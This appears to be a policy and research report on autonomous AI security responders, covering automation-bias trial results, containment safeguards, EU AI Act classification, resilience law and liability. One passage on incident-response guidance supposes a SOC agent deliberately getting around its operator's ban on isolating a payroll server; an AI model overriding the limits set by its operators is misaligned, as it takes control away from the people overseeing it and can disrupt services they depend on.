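Human approval only helps if the person checks the system's verdict before agreeing. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict even when the evidence contradicts it, can prevent this. According to Antipov, analysts who were told "safe" by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without it.

This figure matches the results of a randomised trial at Microsoft, although the trial covered phishing emails, not containment. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes how 167 professional security analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group of 56 saw the AI's verdict and a short explanation for every email. A control group of 52 saw no AI output. The other 59 received the emails in an order chosen by the AI, with likely attacks first, but did not know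 an AI was involved.

The AI had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono introduced mistakes by reversing some verdicts and attaching explanations that fitted the emails. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email with the AI's verdict changed to harmless, and one harmless email with the verdict changed to malicious.

| Email | AI's verdict | Wrong answers by analysts who saw the verdict | Wrong answers by the control group |
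|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Not malicious (planted error) | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |

A wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts 2.7 times as likely to miss an attack, an effect very unlikely to be due to chance. But trusting the AI was fairly reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95% correct, and in their queues this was true. Of the 20 emails with that verdict, analysts who saw it judged about 17 correctly, compared with about 13 in the control group. They did worse overall only if missing an attack is more than about 14 times as bad as raising a false alarm, which may well be the case in a SOC.

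A person approving containment usually has to confirm the opposite verdict, that something is malicious. The trial found no clear automation bias for these verdicts. Analysts accepted 54% of the planted "malicious" verdicts, and the control group wrongly judged 48% of the same emails malicious without prompting. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the verdicts. However, each analyst saw only one such email, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

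These results are still discouraging for prior approval, because the analysts made so many mistakes themselves. If people reviewed containments as accurately as this group judged emails, they would reject about 12 of 99 correct containments and approve a wrong one about half the time. Prior approval would then do more harm than good on ordinary workstations. Analysts may judge containments better than emails, since an incident usually comes with more evidence, but nobody has published a comparable trial.

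The trial may also understate automation bias in daily work. The analysts knew they were in a study and could earn more for speed and accuracy, and one in five of the "malicious" verdicts they saw was wrong. An analyst supervising a system with 99% precision would see one wrong request in a hundred, and after approving 80 correct ones in a row would naturally read the next one less carefully. However, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* found that analysts in a working SOC overruled their assistant and did not trust it blindly.

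Judging an email took about two minutes. (Bono's table gives the times in seconds, but the figures are consistent only if read as minutes.) If judging a containment action takes about as long, most of the delay from requiring prior approval comes from waiting for someone to look at the request.

Approval also can't correct a system that wrongly does nothing, because there is no request to review. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views on language models, found that they worried more about over-reliance than about hallucinations. Their main fear was that a trusted model would let an attack through. Microsoft's phishing product already closes reports it classifies as harmless without an analyst reviewing them. Bono supports this because it saves a lot of time and analysts mostly agree with the AI. But in his trial, analysts who disagreed with the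 AI caught more than half of the planted attacks. Reviewing a random sample of the closed reports would take little time, catch some of the missed attacks, and show how often the AI misses one.

### Which safeguards anyone has tested

Most of these safeguards exist as settings in real products, but there is very little public evidence of how much harm they prevent or how much they reduce protection.

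| Safeguard | Status | Public test of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | In use | None known |
| Emergency administrator accounts | In use | None known |
| Cap on isolated machines | Palo Alto Networks offers it | None known |
| Cap on disabled accounts | ISACA's article recommends it | None known |
| Automatic release | In use | None known |
| Selective isolation | In use | None known |
| Trial runs and staged release | In use | Vendors have published few results |
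| Expiry dates for emergency rules | GitHub plans them | None known |
| Record of actions | In use | None known |
| Human check of the AI's verdict | In use | Randomised trial with phishing emails |
| Fixed list of permitted actions | Research prototypes such as PocketAgents | Small trials |

Vendors could test caps without putting anyone at risk. Microsoft or Palo Alto Networks could use its records of past containments, including the mistaken ones, to calculate what different caps would have done. An administrator choosing a cap needs to know how often a limit of, say, 20 machines per hour would have interrupted a correct response, and the calculation would provide that figure. It couldn't show how an intruder would have used the extra time.

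### How much autonomy to grant

*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for the most autonomy. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous security software, and wants to take AI "off the leash" so that it can find and remove threats without waiting for a person at each step. The speed of recent attacks and Bono's evidence that people often judge badly both support this. Autonomy also helps organisations with nobody to approve actions at 4 a.m. But even Aubley would have staff review and approve decisions to isolate, restart or patch high-value systems.

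A more cautious approach is to let the system act alone only when the action is narrow and easy to reverse. Microsoft's automatic isolation comes close to this, because it applies only to workstations and ends by itself. Antipov would let an AI investigate alone within limits set in advance, but would put tighter limits on its power to block systems, cut off employees or close an investigation. This approach limits the damage from any one mistake, but small actions add up, as they did in Enriquez's test, so it also needs a cap.

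ISACA's article goes further by requiring a person for any action on production systems, the ones the business runs on, while letting the software isolate development and test machines automatically. This keeps the AI from isolating a payment server it doesn't understand on its own. But it also limits automatic containment mostly to the machines the company needs least, while most serious attacks target production systems.

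Practitioners mostly prefer to keep a person involved. Hagen, Øverlier and Helkala reported in 2025 that 79% of analysts favoured a combination of people and AI over full automation. In a Darktrace survey, only 14% of respondents said they let AI act without human approval, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until its explanations improved. The true share with autonomous response may be higher than 14%, because some organisations have it on by default and may not think of it as AI acting alone. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also found that competitive pressure made many practitioners willing to adopt language models despite their concerns. These surveys show what people are comfortable with, but not what would cause the least harm.

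The three positions differ mainly over employees' workstations and ordinary servers. All of them would probably allow software to isolate a test machine without human approval, but none would allow it to shut down a payment server that way. The case for letting software isolate a workstation before an analyst approves is strong, because a mistaken isolation does little harm and the analyst may respond too late or decide wrongly. For ordinary servers, the case depends on whether a narrower action is available and whether someone will answer within minutes.

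An organisation can set different rules for different times of the week. When a critical server shows signs of an attack, the system could immediately block the suspicious connection and ask a person whether to isolate the whole machine. If nobody replied within ten minutes, it could do what the organisation had decided in advance for that server. A hospital might choose to keep its patient records online and accept the risk, while a small manufacturer with nobody on duty at night might prefer to have the server isolated until morning.

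## Whether law and official guidance treat these systems as high-risk

"High-risk" has two meanings for these systems. To an engineer, it is a judgement about how likely a system is to fail and how much harm the failure would do. An autonomous responder's risk depends on the actions it can take, the machines it can reach and how quickly someone could reverse a mistake. In the European Union's AI Act, "high-risk" is a legal category that imposes duties on the company that makes the system and the organisation that uses it.

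The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for companies, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water network as high-risk. Software that could cut off the workstation where operators read the pressure probably isn't high-risk, although a mistaken isolation could also prevent them from seeing a dangerous reading.

### How the AI Act classifies a system

The Act treats two categories of AI as high-risk. The first is AI that is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

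The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that classification under Annex III depends on the purpose the maker intends. The possible scale of an accident does not by itself make a system high-risk. A maker can't avoid the classification just by adding human approval, so a responder that acts alone and one that waits for an analyst would normally have the same legal status.

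*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, sets out three conditions for the critical infrastructure entry. The system must be a safety component. Its use must concern critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", designated by an EU country under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company but not at another.

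The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, and components whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

Recital 55 of the Act makes an exception for components for use "solely for cybersecurity purposes", which should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). The European Commission's draft guidelines follow this and give a further reason to exclude most security tools, which is that components designed only to prevent damage by third parties, presumably including intruders, are not safety components.

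### A hospital and a power company

Applied to tools that can cut off essential services, these rules would probably give the following results.

| System | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security responder on a hospital's computers | Not high-risk | The infrastructure entry omits hospitals |
| Security responder at a power company identified as critical | Not high-risk | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
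| Tool at the same company that handles intrusions and also guides grid shutdowns | Probably high-risk | It also has a safety purpose |
| The same combined tool at a power company not identified as critical | Not high-risk | The user is not a critical entity |
| AI security component built into some wireless devices | Possibly high-risk | Annex I covers radio equipment |

A responder able to isolate every workstation in an emergency department could still fall outside the infrastructure entry, whatever its purpose. Annex I covers medical devices, so a manufacturer that built a responder into a networked patient monitor might have to treat the responder as high-risk. But ordinary security software on a hospital's computers isn't part of a medical device.

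Electricity supply is on the high-risk list, so whether a power company's tool is high-risk depends on what it is for. The European Commission gives the example of a system that monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for cyber threats, which is not high-risk because it serves only cybersecurity. However, that system alerts security staff and works independently of the systems that control the physical grid. A responder that can isolate a control-room computer acts on its own detections and might affect the grid.

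The draft guidelines also exclude a decoy system, or honeypot, that would "neutralise cyber threats on a real-time basis", so acting automatically doesn't by itself make a security tool high-risk. But a honeypot mostly affects the people who break into it, while an incident response system can disconnect the operator's own machines, and the Commission gives no example of a tool that does this.

The Commission's reasoning about another grid tool is harder to apply to a responder. The Commission excludes that tool, which warns operators of impending outages, partly because a wrong warning doesn't cause an outage, whereas a responder can cause one by wrongly isolating a system.

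### Where the exclusion might not hold

The exception covers only tools whose sole purpose is cybersecurity. A power company might buy a single platform that looks for intruders, detects faults in the grid and advises operators when to shut a section down. The Commission lists anomaly detection that supports shutdown decisions as high-risk. The draft guidelines treat several AI systems, including AI agents that work together, as one system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision. Selling the platform as separate modules would therefore not change its status unless the security module worked independently and did not feed into the shutdown advice.

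If the platform fell into the category, the Act's exemptions for narrow or preparatory tasks would probably not apply, because choosing and carrying out a containment action is more than preparation.

The maker defines a product's intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe the product only as cybersecurity. A customer might then connect the product to a plant's emergency shutdown. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's duties. A utility's security team may not realise this when it writes the integration.

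The exception may also be weaker than it looks. Recitals help courts interpret EU law, but they can't override its articles, and the definition of a safety component includes anything whose malfunction endangers people. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte reads the European Commission's guidance similarly, concluding in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the consequences of a malfunction can be enough to make a system a safety component. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that targets farmland for spraying. Its maker may only want to save chemicals, but the system could endanger people nearby if it overlooked them.

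By that reasoning, a responder that could leave a water plant's operators unable to monitor it would also be a safety component. A court would probably still exclude it, since the recital specifically addresses cybersecurity and the Commission mainly considers the protective function when it assesses infrastructure. The answer is less certain for a tool that its maker designed for industrial control systems, where physical harm from a mistaken isolation is easy to foresee.

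The Act exempts cybersecurity only in some places. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, a Commission document on wireless devices treats their AI cybersecurity components as high-risk, with duties that include extensive testing, risk management and documentation. This classification falls under Annex I, so it might apply to a wireless router with a built-in AI system that blocks traffic. It is unlikely to apply to security software that a company later installs on its laptops.

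### When the duties begin

No maker has to meet the high-risk requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and set a date of 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

Many existing products may not have to comply even then. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. It is unclear how the rule applies to security software, which changes constantly. A daily update to detection rules is presumably not a significant design change, but adding the power to isolate servers as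 well as workstations might be.

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the new definition became law. It extended the consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The guidelines are not binding, but national authorities will use them as their starting point, so a maker that departs from them will need to document good reasons.

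Makers and users of any AI system, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it. For a company with an autonomous responder, these measures could reasonably include teaching analysts to recognise the responder's actions.

### Resilience law and the Cyber Resilience Act

Other EU laws are binding and apply to outages whether or not AI was involved. The NIS2 directive, which EU countries implement through national law, covers most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health, including hospitals. They have to manage cybersecurity risks, handle incidents and plan for business continuity. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, and it doesn't require an attacker. A hospital whose own responder shut down its booking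 system could therefore have a reportable incident, even though the main part of NIST's definition would exclude it. If the disruption was significant, the hospital would have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to have plans for containing incidents without delay, to test their systems, and to manage the risks from technology suppliers. A bank therefore has legal reasons both to contain attacks quickly and to make sure that containment doesn't stop its payments.

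NIS2 and DORA mostly regulate the organisations that use security software, while the Cyber Resilience Act regulates the companies that make it. The act is due to apply in full from December 2027 and puts SIEM and intrusion prevention products in stricter classes than ordinary software. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, draft guidance would classify a whole product by its main function, not by each component embedded in it.

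The Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers to minimise their products' harm to the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. Lawmakers probably had hijacked devices in mind, but the wording could also cover a security product that wrongly cuts off healthy servers. This requirement may be the closest thing in EU law to a rule against self-inflicted outages, and it applies whether or not a product is high-risk under the AI Act.

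### Official guidance

The official guidance on automated response is voluntary, and none of the main documents creates a high-risk category for it. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate published advice on SIEM and SOAR platforms with US and other partner agencies. The advice accepts automated containment but recommends that organisations make their alerts reliable before automating responses to them. The agencies do not regard SOAR as a replacement for human responders.

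NIST's Cyber AI Profile applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI, and AI-enabled defence is one of its three areas. The profile is less settled than the SOAR advice because it was issued as a preliminary draft. NIST released it to show its technical direction and ask readers how they would use it, and was still holding working sessions on it in May 2026. The draft can help a company organise its own risk assessment, but it does not legally limit what an autonomous responder may do without human approval.

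In December 2025, US, Australian and other agencies published more cautious joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure an AI system can fail without stopping critical operations. A water plant following these principles would probably not let software isolate a control workstation on its own unless the operators could still run the plant by hand.

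*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA and agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released on 1 May 2026, covers AI agents in general. It advises organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish, a company that writes about AI agents. The law firm Reed Smith describes the guidance as focused on systems of several agents, each with its own language model. The guidance therefore fits the newer SOC agents better than it fits Microsoft's attack disruption, which relies on many other kinds of model.

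The emphasis on reversibility favours temporary isolation over permanent changes, but leaves open whether software should act before a person approves. Faster containment can make an organisation more resilient, so a cautious security team and one that wants more automation could both cite the same advice.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent compromises the limits its operator has set. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term, and they define an agent as a system that uses at least one generative model and software tools to pursue a goal. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work.

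The three agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train and evaluate such agents, but add that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. A SOC agent that deliberately got around a ban on isolating the payroll server could fit their definition of an incident. An agent that mistakenly isolated a laptop it was permitted to isolate would not, and neither would one that followed an attacker's instructions. The document therefore doesn't cover most of the harm an autonomous responder could do.

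The most recent advice puts more weight on speed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, reports numerous intrusions in which attackers used AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. The agents made attacks faster and more numerous, but used familiar methods. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

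*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA's response includes faster containment and advance authorisation. Advance authorisation could mean letting software act or deciding beforehand which people may act. AIAIAI.FYI's news summary, *CISA warns attackers use AI agent frameworks like ARTEX and PentAGI* (2026), suggests the second meaning, since it mentions rehearsing playbooks and naming system owners who can contain incidents. Naming owners in advance would save the time an analyst spends looking for someone with authority, but not the time before an analyst looks at the alert.

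CISA can issue directives that bind federal civilian agencies, and the alert links to one on security updates. The alert's advice on containment is a recommendation, even for those agencies.

### Whether they should be high-risk in law

The argument for a high-risk category is that customers can't get some information and protections on their own. A vendor can switch on the same action for thousands of organisations, none of which sees enough containments to check the vendor's precision figure. If these systems were classed as high-risk, the Act would require makers to manage foreseeable risks, test the system, document its limits, keep logs and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Much of this information is not public today. A small hospital has little power to demand it in a contract, and its patients have no contract with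 the vendor.

Opponents worry that such duties would slow defenders down while attackers are speeding up. The Act's human oversight requirement need not slow them down, because people must be able to understand, interrupt and override a high-risk system but generally don't have to approve each action beforehand. Paperwork is a more serious concern, because a vendor that had to reassess its product after every substantial change might delay a new containment action or leave it out of the European version. The Act lets makers of systems that keep learning plan some changes in the original assessment, but they can't plan for every new kind of attack.

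Duties on users could also burden small teams. An organisation with a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and a manufacturer with two IT staff may have nobody to assign at night. The manufacturer might turn off automatic response to avoid the duty, which would leave it less safe. This objection is weak against the current infrastructure entry, which covers only critical entities, but strong against a category that covered every company using such a tool.

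A better reason to hesitate is that a high-risk AI category would leave out much of the problem. The Act does not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, so an ordinary SOAR playbook could isolate the same servers without falling under it. Most of the well-documented self-inflicted outages had no reported AI involvement. NIS2 and DORA already apply to the disruption, whichever kind of software caused it.

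But those laws mostly make the user responsible for the vendor's decisions. A hospital can report an outage within 24 hours and still have no way to learn how often the same product has cut off other hospitals. A narrower rule could fill this gap by requiring any vendor whose product automatically cuts off machines or accounts, with or without AI, to record each action, tell customers before enabling a new type of action and report serious mistaken containments to a regulator. None of these duties would delay a containment, and they would apply to the product's ability to act, which is what makes it dangerous.

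### Who answers for a vendor's default setting

If a vendor's default setting causes an outage, the organisation that used the product usually has to answer to its regulator and the public first. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it relies on a supplier. NIS2 requires an organisation's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and managers can be liable for failures. Not knowing the setting was on would probably be a poor defence, because finding out is part of managing the risk.

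Whether the organisation can then recover its losses from the vendor depends mostly on their contract. Software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability and exclude lost profits, which may be most of the cost of an outage. Even with a cap, a customer may be able to sue for more. After a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike. In May 2025 a judge in the US state of Georgia let most of Delta's claims proceed, including one for gross negligence. The judge did not find CrowdStrike at fault, only that Delta could try to prove its case. The case also involved software that crashed computers rather than containing them, but a company whose responder isolated all its servers by default could make similar arguments.

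People who suffer physical harm may soon have a more direct claim. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. A patient could claim against the maker if a defective responder caused an injury by cutting off equipment. The patient would still have to show that the responder was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could be hard if the hospital also had no backup procedure. The hospital can't claim under the directive for cancelled appointments or lost income.

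How much blame the vendor and the customer each deserve depends on what they could have controlled. Customers could do little to prevent the DigiCert mistake. Responsibility for the Entra lockouts is less clear, because they also depended on the customers' own blocking policies. A vendor should bear more responsibility for a default setting than for one the customer turned on, because the vendor chose the default and knows most about the product's errors. The customer is more likely to know which server handles payments and whether anyone can log in after a lockout.

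ExecutiveGov lists accountability among the five groups of risk in the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. A contract can reduce that risk in advance by specifying who may change the default, how much notice the vendor must give before adding a new action, and who must help restore service at night. It can also require the vendor to hand over the logs. Without them, a customer may be unable to show that the product, rather than its own staff, caused an outage.
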